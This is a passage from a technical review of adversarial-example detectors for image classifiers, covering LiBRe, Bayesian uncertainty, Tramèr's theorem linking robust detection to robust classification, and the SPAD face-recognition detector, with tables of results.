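| C&W | 0.985 | 0.0363 |
| PGD | 0.994 | 0.2211 |
| MIM | 0.996 | 0.1627 |
| TIM | 0.994 | 0.1990 |
| DIM | 1.000 | 0.9998 |
| FGSM, $\ell_2$ | 0.995 | 0.9627 |
| BIM, $\ell_2$ | 0.983 | 0.2537 |
| PGD, $\ell_2$ | 0.993 | 0.2213 |

Seven of the ten attacks push the AUROC to about 0.25 or lower, so the altered images look less suspicious than most natural ones. LiBRe is easy to attack this way because its score is a smooth function of the image and there are only 20 network versions, so an attacker with full access can include them all in the calculation. The gradient of LID's score is harder to follow because the score depends on neighbour distances.

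The three high scores are not reassuring, because the attacker chooses the attack and would choose C&W. FGSM takes one large step in a direction computed at the original image, so it cannot correct the features after the label has changed. DIM takes many steps, but it computes each gradient on a randomly resized copy, and lowering the variance for that copy may do little to lower it for the final image given to the detector.

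Deng and colleagues concede that LiBRe will probably fail against an attacker with full access, but maintain that it is powerful if its workings stay hidden. They suggest training it on full-access attacks as future work.

### Bayesian detection under closer examination

Feng and colleagues checked the code behind several earlier claims that Bayesian networks were good at detecting attacks. Smith and Gal had reported in 2018 that Monte Carlo dropout could detect adversarial pictures of cats and dogs. Feng and colleagues found that the code for that work leaked statistics between test images, cropped the noisy images wrongly and applied the softmax twice. After they corrected these errors, detection was no better than random.

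The double softmax is easy to overlook. Attack software is usually designed to take raw outputs and apply the softmax itself, but most Bayesian networks already return probabilities. The second softmax weakens the gradient, so the attack fails and the network looks robust. This error and another in how the code averaged gradients led to reports that Bayesian networks classified over 90% of PGD examples from MNIST correctly. In the corrected tests, the figure was about 2% for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and below 0.1% for mean-field inference.

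Feng and colleagues then ran their own detection tests on equal mixtures of natural and adversarial images. They rejected the images with the most uncertain predictions first and averaged the accuracy on the remaining images over rejection rates from 0% to 99%. If the attack always succeeds and the network is otherwise accurate, a perfect detector scores 87.5%, a random one 50% and the worst possible one 12.5%. PGD+, an attack they designed for these tests, uses 40 steps to change the label and another 40 to reduce the uncertainty.

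| Dataset | Method | FGSM | PGD | PGD+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 86.7% | 63.2% | 60.2% |
| MNIST | Monte Carlo dropout | 83.3% | 24.6% | 27.3% |
| FashionMNIST | Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 76.2% | 47.7% | 41.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Monte Carlo dropout | 77.0% | 22.9% | 19.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Mean-field inference | 82.4% | 19.8% | 19.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Function-space inference | 85.2% | 20.8% | 20.1% |

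Function-space inference is a newer variational method that works with the functions a network can compute instead of its individual weights. It fares no better than the older methods. Ordinary PGD, which ignores uncertainty, already drives most of the results far below 50%. The FGSM results look much better, partly because the attack is weak. On CIFAR-10, the network with function-space inference still classified 44% of the FGSM examples correctly.

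Feng and colleagues say that all the methods failed, but Hamiltonian Monte Carlo stayed above chance on MNIST, the easiest dataset, even under PGD+. It is the most faithful approximation to the posterior, but nobody can yet run it on a network the size of ResNet-50.

These results do not transfer directly to LiBRe. Feng and colleagues measured uncertainty in the averaged class probabilities, where LiBRe also fails, and they excluded LiBRe from their tests because they considered it an added module rather than a true Bayesian network. But their results do undermine the theory behind LiBRe. If Bayesian uncertainty does not reveal attacks by itself, LiBRe's good scores must come in large part from the noise term and its use of features.

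### Noise as a harmless input

Long, Lin and Yang (2024) re-tested LiBRe in *Adversarial Detection with a Dynamically Stable System*. They counted images as normal even if they contained random noise as strong as the attack, and trained a logistic regression on each detector's output. The attack budget was 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 0.3 of the brightness range on MNIST. The table gives LiBRe's AUROC.

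| Dataset and network | FGSM | PGD | C&W | DeepFool | Square | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG19 | 0.748 | 0.632 | 0.832 | 0.858 | 0.837 | 0.651 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 0.783 | 0.581 | 0.883 | 0.902 | 0.922 | 0.558 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG19 | 0.798 | 0.537 | 0.802 | 0.845 | 0.803 | 0.534 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 0.806 | 0.739 | 0.827 | 0.819 | 0.814 | 0.666 |
| MNIST, LeNet | 0.986 | 0.965 | 0.975 | 0.976 | 0.997 | 0.941 |

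A detector that responds to any noise might be unable to tell an attack from random noise. If half the normal images were clean and half noisy, it would rank attacked images above all the clean ones and, on average, half the noisy ones, for an AUROC of 0.75. If it scored random noise higher than the attack, the AUROC could fall to 0.5. All eight scores for PGD and AutoAttack on the two CIFAR datasets lie between these values, as one would expect of a detector that has learned to react to uniform noise.

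Not all the results fit. On MNIST, LiBRe separated attacks from noise very well and had the best average of the six existing detectors tested. The tests also come from a paper proposing a competing detector, and small CIFAR images may suit LiBRe less well than ImageNet photographs. Still, the tests include a control that Deng and colleagues left out.

### Uncertainty as a target and as a signal since 2025

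LiBRe's advantage over Monte Carlo dropout is also weaker evidence than it seemed in 2021. *Unreliable Uncertainty Estimates with Monte Carlo Dropout* (2025) compares dropout with benchmark posteriors from Gaussian processes and Bayesian networks, and concludes that dropout's uncertainty estimates are unreliable.

*Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) presents general methods for steering a Bayesian model's uncertainty as well as its predictions. The attacker sets a target, such as a particular entropy or a complete distribution over the answers, and follows an estimated gradient towards it. In the basic attack, the attacker knows the model and estimates the gradient from samples of its weights and predictions, so the randomness of a Bayesian network does not prevent the attack. LiBRe hinders the attack even less, because its 20 versions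 are fixed.

Defenders still use variance. USAD, the batch detector by Zhou and colleagues, uses it in two other forms. It compares how widely the features of different images in a batch are spread, and it adds Gaussian noise to each image to see how the features change. Both measurements need only one version of the network.

Zhou and colleagues note that an attack can make features more or less dispersed than those of natural images, so USAD tests for a difference in spread in either direction. With batches of only 10 images, all adversarial at a budget of 4/255, it detected nearly every one. They also report that it withstood an attack designed against it. These results are for batches, so they do not show how well variance would work on single images.

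## 2022: A proof linking robust detection to robust classification

Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that rejecting adversarial images and classifying them correctly are nearly equivalent tasks if computing time does not matter. The paper appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2022. It shows how to turn a detector that withstands every attack within a budget of $\epsilon$ into a classifier that withstands every attack within $\epsilon/2$, though that classifier may be far too slow to run. The theorem still lets a reader judge a claim about a detector by what it would imply for classification, where the best achievable results are much better known.

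### Robust risk with and without rejection

The theorem treats the protected model and its detector as one system, $g$. For each input, $g$ outputs either a label or $\bot$, meaning rejection. A plain classifier $f$ always outputs a label.

The robust risk of a classifier is the share of natural inputs for which an attacker can find at least one successful perturbation within the budget:

$$R^{\epsilon}_{\mathrm{adv}}(f) = \Pr_{(x,y)}\big[\,\exists\, \hat{x} : d(x,\hat{x}) \le \epsilon \ \text{ and }\ f(\hat{x}) \ne y\,\big]$$

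One minus this risk is the robust accuracy. For a system that can reject inputs, the definition becomes

$$R^{\epsilon}_{\mathrm{adv\text{-}det}}(g) = \Pr_{(x,y)}\big[\,g(x) \ne y \ \text{ or }\ \exists\, \hat{x} : d(x,\hat{x}) \le \epsilon \ \text{ and }\ g(\hat{x}) \notin \{y, \bot\}\,\big].$$

The system may reject an altered image or label it correctly, but it must label the natural image correctly. Without that condition, a system that rejected everything would have no risk.

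### From a detector to a classifier

Suppose that $g$ has a robust risk with detection of $\beta$ at distance $\epsilon$. The classifier $f$ handles a received image $\hat{x}$ as follows:

1. Run $g$ on $\hat{x}$. If $g$ accepts the image, output its label.
2. If $g$ rejects it, search the ball of radius $\epsilon/2$ around $\hat{x}$ for any image $x'$ that $g$ accepts, and output the label of $x'$.
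3. If the ball contains no such image, output a random label.

To see why this works, take a natural image $x$ on which $g$ is robust. Then $g$ labels $x$ correctly, and every image within $\epsilon$ of $x$ gets either the correct label or a rejection. An attacker now moves $x$ to $\hat{x}$, at most $\epsilon/2$ away. If $g$ accepts $\hat{x}$, its label is correct. If $g$ rejects $\hat{x}$, the search cannot come back empty, because $x$ itself lies in the ball and $g$ accepts it. The search may find some other accepted image $x'$ first, but by the triangle inequality

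$$d(x,x') \le d(x,\hat{x}) + d(\hat{x},x') \le \frac{\epsilon}{2} + \frac{\epsilon}{2} = \epsilon.$$

So $x'$ also lies within $\epsilon$ of $x$, and its label must be correct. Therefore $f$ is robust at $\epsilon/2$ on every image where $g$ is robust at $\epsilon$, and the robust risk of $f$ is at most $\beta$.

An image with a single pixel shows where the factor of 2 comes from. Suppose the pixel's brightness is 100, the label is "cat", and the system either answers "cat" or rejects at any brightness from 92 to 108. If an attacker moves the brightness to 104 and the system rejects it, the search covers 100 to 108, where every accepted value is labeled "cat". If the attacker could move it to 105, the search would need a radius of 5 to be sure of covering 100, so it would extend to 110, where the system might accept the image as a dog.

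Tramèr compares the construction to error-correcting codes. A code that can detect a certain number of errors in a message can correct half as many, by choosing the valid message closest to the received one.

The theorem also carries limits on classifiers over to detectors. Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues had proved that, for certain artificial tasks, any classifier with a low error on natural inputs must have a high robust risk at some budget $\epsilon$. A system with a detector must then have a high robust risk at $2\epsilon$, since otherwise the construction would produce a classifier that their proof rules out. (Tramèr gives the budget as $\epsilon/2$ at this point, which seems to be a slip.)

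### From a classifier to a detector

The converse starts from a classifier $f$ with a robust risk of $\beta$ at distance $\epsilon/2$. The new system outputs the label $f(\hat{x})$ if $f$ gives the same label to every image within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$, and otherwise rejects $\hat{x}$.

If $f$ is robust on a natural image $x$, it gives the correct label to all images within $\epsilon/2$ of $x$, so the system accepts $x$ and labels it correctly. If the system also accepts an altered image $\hat{x}$ up to $\epsilon$ away, the image halfway between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ lies within $\epsilon/2$ of both. $f$ gives this halfway image the correct label because $f$ is robust on $x$, and the same label as $\hat{x}$ because the system accepted $\hat{x}$. The label of $\hat{x}$ is therefore correct, and the robust risk with detection is at most $\beta$ at distance $\epsilon$.

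In this direction, the system rejects natural images that lie too close to a decision boundary, so its accuracy on natural images falls to the robust accuracy of the original classifier.

Certified classifiers offer some evidence that the factor of 2 is realistic. A certified classifier comes with a way to prove that no perturbation within the budget changes the label of a particular image. Huan Zhang and colleagues certified 39% of CIFAR-10 images at 4/255 and 33% at 8/255. The converse predicts detectors with the same accuracies at 8/255 and 16/255, and a certified detector by Fatemeh Sheikholeslami and colleagues reached 37% and 32% at those budgets. Tramèr notes that the theorem matters less for certified methods, because extra computing time could plausibly improve them.

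### What a detector's error rates imply

Most papers on detection do not report a robust risk, but an upper limit follows from three error rates:

$$R^{\epsilon}_{\mathrm{adv\text{-}det}} \le \text{clean error} + \text{false-positive rate} + \text{miss rate}$$

The clean error is the share of natural images that the model mislabels, and the miss rate is the share of images that an attack can alter so that the model mislabels them and the detector doesn't flag them. The sum can count the same image more than once, so the true risk may be lower.

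Suppose a paper on CIFAR-10 reports 5% for each of these at a budget of 8/255. The robust risk is then at most 15%, so the theorem gives a classifier that is at least 85% robust at 4/255. When Tramèr wrote his paper, the best classifier trained without external data was about 79% robust at that budget, so the detector would have implied a breakthrough in classification that its authors had probably not noticed.

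The comparison is less clear in 2026. RobustBench, the standard leaderboard for robust classifiers, tests CIFAR-10 at 8/255. In April 2026 its best entry had an accuracy of 73.71% under attack and 93.68% on natural images. That model's accuracy at 4/255 must lie between these figures, because a smaller budget leaves the attacker fewer images to choose from. The 2021 model's 79% at 4/255 was about three-fifths of the way from its accuracy at 8/255 to its accuracy on natural images. The same pattern would put the newer model at about 86%. This rough guess suggests that an implied 85% would now be close to the best known result instead of well beyond it.

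Progress has been slow since then. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a study of how much accuracy robust models lose on natural images, notes that the newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024. It also quotes a higher record, 75.28% for MeanSparse, but the leaderboard now lists that model at 73.10% after a stronger attack.

The same three error rates at 16/255 would still be hard to believe, since they imply a robust accuracy of 85% at 8/255, about 11 points above the record. If each rate were 3%, the implied accuracy would be 91%. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, who produced the leading model, predict in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) that robust accuracy at 8/255 will level off near 90% however much data and computing power developers use. In a small study, they estimated that people also score about 90%, because some attacked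 images no longer show what their label says.

The converse suggests what detection could achieve with unlimited computing time. Applied to the leading classifier, it produces a detector with a robust accuracy of at least 73.71% at 16/255. This detector would also reject at least 20% of natural images, namely those that the classifier labels correctly but not robustly.

### The check of fourteen detectors

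Tramèr applied the conversion to 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the reported results implied a classifier more robust than the best one he could find. The table shows ten of the 16 results he examined. It includes LID, kernel density, the log-odds test, NIC (neural network invariant checking), and detectors by Hendrycks and Gimpel and by Raghuram, Lee, Jha, Yu and their respective colleagues. The implied accuracies are lower limits.

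| Detector | Dataset | Attack budget $\epsilon$ | Implied robust accuracy at $\epsilon/2$ | Best classifier at $\epsilon/2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LID | MNIST | $\ell_2$, 4.2 | 99% | 72% |
| Raghuram et al. | MNIST | $\ell_2$, 8.9 | 74% | 0% |
| Kernel density | CIFAR-10 | $\ell_2$, 2.7 | 43% | 36% |
| Lee et al. | CIFAR-10 | $\ell_\infty$, 20/255 | 81% | 59% |
| NIC | CIFAR-10 | $\ell_\infty$, 4/255 | 96% | 85% |
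| Log-odds test | CIFAR-10 | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 66% | 79% |
| NIC | ImageNet | $\ell_\infty$, 2/255 | 68% | 55% |
| Jha et al. | ImageNet | $\ell_\infty$, 2/255 | 30% | 55% |
| Hendrycks and Gimpel | ImageNet | $\ell_\infty$, 10/255 | 76% | 30% |
| Yu et al. | ImageNet | $\ell_\infty$, 26/255 | 7% | 5% |

Tramèr describes the implied classifiers as far better than the state of the art. That fits most of the 12, but the classifier implied by Yu and colleagues' detector would beat the state of the art by only two percentage points.

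The result for Raghuram and colleagues is the easiest to reject, although they tested their detector against attackers who knew about it. A budget of 8.9 is much larger than the average distance between an MNIST digit and the nearest digit of another class. An attacker could often replace a 3 with a real 8, and no detector could flag that image without also flagging natural ones. The attack in their tests was evidently much weaker than the budget allowed.

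Some of these verdicts would change with newer classifiers. NIC's result on ImageNet implies 68% robust accuracy at 1/255. Bunzel lists a model with 62.12% at 4/255 and 78.80% on natural images, so 68% at the much smaller budget would no longer be surprising. NIC's result on CIFAR-10 remains surprising, because it implies 96% at 2/255, which is higher than the leading robust model's accuracy on natural images. Lee and colleagues' result also remains surprising, because it implies 81% at 10/255, while the record is 73.71% at the easier budget of 8/255.

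The log-odds test and the detector by Jha and colleagues are the two exceptions among the 14. The log-odds test passed the check even though attackers who knew about the detector had already defeated it by 2020. The check can expose implausibly strong claims, but it can miss modest claims that are also wrong.

### Attackers, distances and computing time

The theorem concerns worst-case attackers. The classifier it constructs outputs the label of any accepted image in the ball, so a single wrongly labelled image that the detector accepts can be enough to cause an error, even if no standard attack would produce that image. A detector could catch 99% of PGD examples and still accept many such images. We therefore can't infer anything about classification from high scores against attackers unaware of the detector, and the theorem is no reason to doubt those scores.

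Many of the 14 papers had tested only fixed attacks, and Tramèr read their results as estimates of the worst case. That is fair for papers that claim general robustness, but less fair for those that claim only to catch the attacks they tested. The theorem is relevant to results from detector-aware attacks, such as those for LiBRe, which fell well below chance on seven of ten attacks, and those for Perturbation Forgery, the 2024 detector by Wang and colleagues.

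An AUROC cannot be used in the conversion either, because it does not determine a false-positive rate or a miss rate. With an AUROC of 0.95, the sum of these two rates at the best threshold can range from 5% to about 32%. With a clean error of 5%, those sums imply robust accuracies of 90% and about 63%. For this reason, Tramèr left out papers that reported only an AUROC.

The proof also needs a distance that obeys the triangle inequality. The usual measure of a sticker or patch, the number of adjacent pixels it covers, does not obey it. If one patch turns $x$ into $\hat{x}$ and another patch elsewhere turns $\hat{x}$ into $x'$, the difference between $x$ and $x'$ is two separate patches, which no single patch could produce. The theorem therefore does not cover most physical attacks, or generative attacks that have no distance limit.

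Computing time is the most debatable limit. At a budget of 4/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to nine levels, so the ball can contain about $10^{2931}$ images. A gradient-based search might quickly find one that the detector accepts, but it isn't guaranteed to. Someone could therefore accept a detector's results and reply that robust classification is also possible, but very slow.

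Tramèr doubts that slowness would help so much. The construction uses the trained detector as it is and needs no further training data, and he argues that a lack of data limits robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power does. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 can reach 100% robust accuracy on the training images, so the difficulty is generalising to new ones. Results from Bartoldson and colleagues partly support this. Their record model needed 300 million synthetic images, but larger models also helped, and they estimate that matching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations even with unlimited data.

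Their estimate concerns training, whereas the classifier in the proof does its extra computation after it receives the image. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, proved that computation at this stage can help. Under cryptographic assumptions, they constructed tasks on which a defence that keeps computing after it receives the input withstands attacks that defeat every comparable defence with a fixed model. These are artificial generative tasks, where an input can have many valid answers, so the result does not show that a slow search would help with photographs. Tramèr's doubt therefore rests on experience with image classifiers rather than on a general law.

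Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Two Heads are Better than One*, used the step from classifier to detector to design a defence. Their system adjusts its model to the unlabelled test images, then classifies or rejects each one. On CIFAR-10 it reached a robust accuracy of 73.9% at 8/255, which they compare with 66.6% for the best classifier at the same budget. Tramèr's theorem suggests comparing it instead with a classifier at 4/255, and the best of these reached about 79% in 2021. The theorem does not strictly apply to a model that changes with its test data, but the 79% figure shows how much of an apparent gain can come from the option to reject.

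## 2023: SPAD, detection learned from artificially perturbed faces

Tramèr's theorem concerns attackers who may use any perturbation within a budget. In 2023, Wang and colleagues had the more practical aim of detecting the known kinds of attack on face recognition without training on any of them or changing the recognition system.

A face recognition system turns each photograph into a feature vector and reports a match if two vectors are similar enough. SPAD is a separate classifier, so unlike LID and LiBRe it needs no access to the network that makes these vectors. It trains on real faces, half of them with artificial marks that Wang and colleagues call self-perturbations, and learns to tell the marked faces from the unmarked ones.

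Deepfake researchers had already used a similar idea. *Detecting Deepfakes with Self-Blended Images* (2022) describes a detector trained on fakes that are each made from a single real photograph. The method makes two versions of the photograph that differ slightly in properties such as colour, then uses a mask to blend part of one into the other. This produces the inconsistencies of a face swap.

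Wang and colleagues describe SPAD as the first detector of adversarial faces to train on only real faces and their self-perturbations. Deb, Liu and Jain (2020) also used no ready-made attack examples for their earlier detector, *FaceGuard*. They trained a generator to produce varied perturbations while the detector learned to recognise them. But the generator needs full access to a face recognition network, because it is trained to produce perturbations that stop this network from matching the face. Unlike SPAD, FaceGuard therefore runs its own attack during training.

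### Two assumptions about attacks

Wang and colleagues assume that gradient-based attacks leave similar noise because they all compute their changes from gradients. To check this, they trained a separate detector on each of five attacks and tested it on all five. Four of the attacks are gradient-based and had a budget of 5/255, while the fifth, Adv-Makeup, uses a GAN. Each column of the table gives the share of adversarial faces that one detector caught.

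| Test attack | Trained on FGSM | Trained on PGD | Trained on DIM | Trained on TIM | Trained on Adv-Makeup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 100% | 99.4% | 98.7% | 71.3% | 22.1% |
| PGD | 99.9% | 100% | 99.4% | 85.8% | 19.9% |
| DIM | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.6% | 79.5% | 19.5% |
| TIM | 49.2% | 6.8% | 2.2% | 93.2% | 23.2% |
| Adv-Makeup | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 98.5% |

FGSM, PGD and DIM do seem to leave similar noise. TIM, with its smoothed gradients, fits the assumption less well.

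The SPAD paper also uses k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to sort the noise of seven gradient-based attacks into seven clusters. It says that each attack's noise always appears in two or more clusters, which would suggest that the attacks are similar, but its own table shows FGSM, PGD and MIM in only one cluster each. Only BIM, DIM and RFGSM, a version of FGSM that starts with a random step, mix thoroughly. So k-means could separate several attacks by their noise, although a detector can still use whatever the attacks have in common.

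For GAN attacks, Wang and colleagues assume that the changes are concentrated in regions with fine detail, such as the eyes, nose and mouth, and expect them to show up as odd colours with soft edges. Recognition networks are said to focus most on these regions, so a GAN that has to fool the network while keeping the face natural would concentrate its changes there.

Of the three generative attacks in the SPAD experiments, Adv-Makeup and AdvFaces fit this description well. Adv-Makeup adds natural-looking eye shadow around the eyes, according to *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023). *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks* (2026) reports that AdvFaces alters the eyes, nose and mouth. AMT-GAN fits less well. It copies a complete makeup style from a reference photograph, and *Face Encryption via Frequency-Restricted Identity-Agnostic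 Attacks* (2023) notes that its perturbations cover the whole face.

### The three self-perturbations

Point-wise noise gives every pixel its own random change. Block-wise noise picks scattered points and applies the same change to all the pixels in a random neighbourhood of each. Along a row of six pixels, point-wise noise might be +3, −5, +1, −2, +4, −1, and block-wise noise +3, +3, +3, −4, −4, −4. For each image, training randomly applies one of the two patterns or their sum, clipped to ±5 brightness levels. The point-wise pattern is much like LiBRe's uniform noise, while the block-wise pattern is coarser and closer to the smoothed noise of TIM.

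To imitate GAN attacks, SPAD uses small patches of gradient colour. "Gradient" here refers to a gradual change of colour across the patch and has nothing to do with the gradient of a loss. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Apply the Sobel operator, a filter that measures how sharply the brightness changes at each pixel.
2. Use facial landmarks, which are points that a program places on features such as the corners of the eyes, to outline the area around the eyes, nose tip and mouth.
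3. Inside the outline, keep the pixels with a Sobel value above 50.
4. Choose a small random share of these pixels, with a probability between 1.6% and 4.0% for each.
5. Place colour patches around the chosen pixels. Each patch measures between 2 and 25 pixels on each side.
6. Clip the changes to a random limit between 10 and 70 brightness levels and add them to the photograph.

With the usual Sobel weights, a vertical edge between areas of brightness 100 and 120 has a value of 80, so step 3 keeps it. A cheek that brightens by 1 level per pixel has a value of 8, so step 3 discards it. The limit in step 6 is far higher than the 5 levels allowed for the noise patterns, because a GAN can make larger changes as long as they look natural.

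The paper is inconsistent about step 3. The text selects pixels whose values "surpass a threshold", and the appendix also requires a value over 50, but the listing of Algorithm 2 selects pixels below the threshold. The version in the conference proceedings contains the same contradiction. The text is almost certainly right, because the listing would put the smoothest pixels into a set labeled high-frequency. Perturbation Forgery, Wang and colleagues' 2024 detector, also keeps the points above its Sobel threshold. Implementing the 2023 listing literally would put the patches on smooth skin.

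### A classifier that keeps the highest regional score

The classifier is an XceptionNet, a convolutional network, pretrained on ImageNet. Such a network normally averages its features over the whole image before classifying it, so a small patch of odd colour has little influence when most of the face looks normal.

SPAD instead divides the image into a grid of 7 by 7 regions, scores each region and keeps the maximum. Suppose there are 16 regions, with positive scores for adversarial and negative scores for natural. If one region scores +6 and the other fifteen score −3, the average is

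$$\frac{6 + 15 \times (-3)}{16} \approx -2.4,$$

and the classifier would call the image natural. The maximum is 6, so SPAD calls it adversarial. A majority vote would fail too, by fifteen to one.

Wang and colleagues compared the three rules on the GAN attacks, without the outlier loss described below. Against Adv-Makeup, the AUROC was 0.951 for the maximum, 0.898 for the average and 0.875 for voting. Against AMT-GAN, the scores were 0.884, 0.819 and 0.804.

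Taking the maximum score also makes the detector more sensitive to a mistake in a single region. If each of the 49 regions of a natural face independently had a 0.1% chance of a high score, about 4.8% of natural faces would be flagged. This is only an illustration, because neighbouring regions are not independent. A defender would need to know the false-positive rate, but the paper reports AUROC scores for its main tests, which don't give that rate at a chosen threshold.

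### Virtual outliers

A classifier trained to recognise three artificial patterns may accept an adversarial face that resembles none of them, so Wang and colleagues added a loss term that tightens the boundary around real faces.

They assume that the feature vectors of real faces follow a Gaussian distribution and estimate its mean $\hat\mu$ and covariance $\hat\Sigma$. They then draw random vectors from this distribution and keep those with a low probability density. These are the virtual outliers, which exist only as features, so nobody has to create images for them. In one dimension, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a density threshold of 0.054 would keep the draws more than 2 away from zero, about 4.6% of the total.

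Let $s$ be an outlier score that a small network computes from a feature vector. With $v$ for a virtual outlier and $x$ for a real face, the added loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{out}} = \mathbb{E}_{v}\big[\ln(1+e^{-s(v)})\big] + \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\ln(1+e^{s(x)})\big].$$

An outlier with a score of 3 contributes 0.05 to the loss, while a real face with the same score contributes 3.05. Training therefore raises the scores of outliers and lowers those of real faces. The term has a weight of 0.1 in the total loss. It affects the features learned during training, but the detector's final decision comes from the regional scores.

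The method comes from *VOS* (virtual outlier synthesis), by Du, Wang and colleagues (2022). They wanted networks to detect unfamiliar objects, such as a moose in front of a car whose object detector was not trained on moose. They fitted a Gaussian to the features of each class and generated outliers in feature space because whole images are harder to synthesise. Their outlier score was a learned function of the classifier's energy.

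SPAD replaces the energy with $-f$, where $f$ is a linear function of the features. The change is small because, with one class and one output, the sum in the energy formula has a single term, and the energy is $-\ln e^{f(x)} = -f(x)$.

Untargeted attacks lower the energy of the network they target. SPAD is a separate network, so an attacker unaware of it does not optimise SPAD's outputs. This makes it more reasonable to treat adversarial faces as outliers, though an attacker who knows about SPAD could still target its outputs.

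### Results against gradient-based attacks

The experiments used LFW (Labeled Faces in the Wild), which has 13,233 photographs of 5,749 people, and CelebA-HQ, which has 30,000 high-resolution photographs of celebrities. The gradient-based attacks targeted ArcFace, a widely used face recognition network. For each attack, the test set had 1,000 real and 1,000 adversarial faces.

The baselines include LID and SID, both trained on FGSM examples. SID is an adversarial detector that uses wavelet transforms. ODIN, Mahalanobis distance and ReAct are methods for recognising unfamiliar inputs and need no attack examples. TIPIM is a gradient-based attack designed for faces. The table gives AUROC scores, and every column except the last is for CelebA-HQ.

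| Attack | LID | SID | ODIN | Mahalanobis | ReAct | SPAD | SPAD, LFW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.820 | 0.967 | 0.767 | 0.941 | 0.936 | 0.997 | 1.000 |
| BIM | 0.552 | 0.792 | 0.757 | 0.916 | 0.907 | 0.990 | 1.000 |
| PGD | 0.525 | 0.634 | 0.758 | 0.916 | 0.905 | 0.996 | 1.000 |
| RFGSM | 0.544 | 0.728 | 0.757 | 0.917 | 0.906 | 0.994 | 1.000 |
| MIM | 0.577 | 0.845 | 0.750 | 0.907 | 0.899 | 0.981 | 0.999 |
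| DIM | 0.537 | 0.764 | 0.760 | 0.932 | 0.923 | 0.995 | 0.997 |
| TIM | 0.540 | 0.810 | 0.724 | 0.919 | 0.919 | 0.962 | 1.000 |
| TIPIM | 0.593 | 0.852 | 0.722 | 0.874 | 0.873 | 0.917 | 1.000 |

SPAD has the highest score in every row. LID is close to chance on every attack except FGSM, the one it was trained on, and it also transferred poorly in other tests. Mahalanobis distance is the strongest competitor, and SPAD's lead over it shrinks to about 0.04 on TIM and TIPIM.

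However, nearly all the attacks in these tests probably failed to fool ArcFace. The appendix gives success rates for seven of the attacks at two settings of the match threshold. At 5/255, the budget of the main experiments, the rates were between 0.01% and 1.72%. Wang and colleagues used smaller steps in the main experiments, which they say may help the attacks slightly. In their review, Aldahdooh and colleagues counted only successful adversarial examples, and very few of these faces would meet that rule. The scores show that SPAD detects the noise that attacks add, but they are little evidence of how well it detects faces that fool the system.

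This may matter less than it seems, because successful attacks would usually need more noise, which might make them easier to detect. At 10/255, DIM succeeded on more than 80% of faces. The paper has no SPAD results at the larger budgets, but it reports results for another detector, an XceptionNet trained on FGSM faces at 5/255. This detector caught 99.7% of FGSM faces at that budget and 100% at 10/255 and 15/255, but only 54.3% at 3/255. FGSM is a poor test of any defence for ArcFace, though, because even at 20/255 it fooled the network on about 5% of faces at most.

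### Results against GANs and altered accessories

SPAD scored lower on the two GAN attacks than on most gradient-based ones, but its advantage over the other detectors was larger, at least on Adv-Makeup. Those detectors included two designed for face forgeries, one by Yang He and colleagues and one by Yuchen Luo and colleagues.

| Detector | Adv-Makeup | AMT-GAN |
|---|---|---|
| He et al. | 0.525 | 0.882 |
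| Luo et al. | 0.618 | 0.651 |
| ODIN | 0.633 | 0.697 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.723 | 0.782 |
| ReAct | 0.776 | 0.829 |
| SPAD | 0.966 | 0.897 |

On AMT-GAN, He and colleagues' face forgery detector scored within 0.015 of SPAD, so Wang and colleagues' conclusion that face forgery detection does not generalise to adversarial faces is too strong. Wang and colleagues attribute SPAD's lower score on this attack to less obvious local colour errors, which is plausible because AMT-GAN changes the whole face.

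The published code for *SPAD* (Wang, Xian and colleagues, 2023) loads one network to test gradient-based attacks on CelebA-HQ and another to test GAN attacks. The scores for the two kinds of attack evidently come from different detectors, although the paper describes a single system. A defender would have to run both detectors to get both levels of protection, and the combined false-positive rate could be as high as the sum of their individual rates.

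In the appendix, SPAD scored 0.998 against adversarial stickers, 0.924 against glasses and 0.986 against face masks, on photographs from the VGGFace2 collection. LID scored no more than 0.647 on any of them. Wang and colleagues explain that these attacks are easier to detect because the editing leaves obvious traces. Real glasses in front of a camera would leave no such traces, so these scores may overstate how well SPAD detects physical attacks. The paper doesn't report how often SPAD flags people wearing ordinary glasses or masks. Without the colour patches, the method also worked on general images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

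A more serious limitation is that SPAD, though it may not need examples of the attack, does need training photographs that resemble those it will examine. Wang and colleagues report, without giving a figure, that a detector trained on LFW fails to detect adversarial faces made from CelebA-HQ. A company that changes its cameras might therefore have to retrain SPAD.

### What each part contributes

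Wang and colleagues removed parts of the method in turn and measured the AUROC on CelebA-HQ. The last three rows are for a plain XceptionNet with a single self-perturbation, and have no DIM score.

| Variant | FGSM | DIM | TIM | TIPIM | Adv-Makeup | AMT-GAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.997 | 0.995 | 0.962 | 0.917 | 0.966 | 0.897 |
| FGSM examples instead of self-perturbations | 1.000 | 0.925 | 0.724 | 0.661 | 0.521 | 0.508 |
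| No regional maximum | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.968 | 0.885 | 0.900 | 0.820 |
| No outlier loss | 0.997 | 0.990 | 0.955 | 0.912 | 0.951 | 0.884 |
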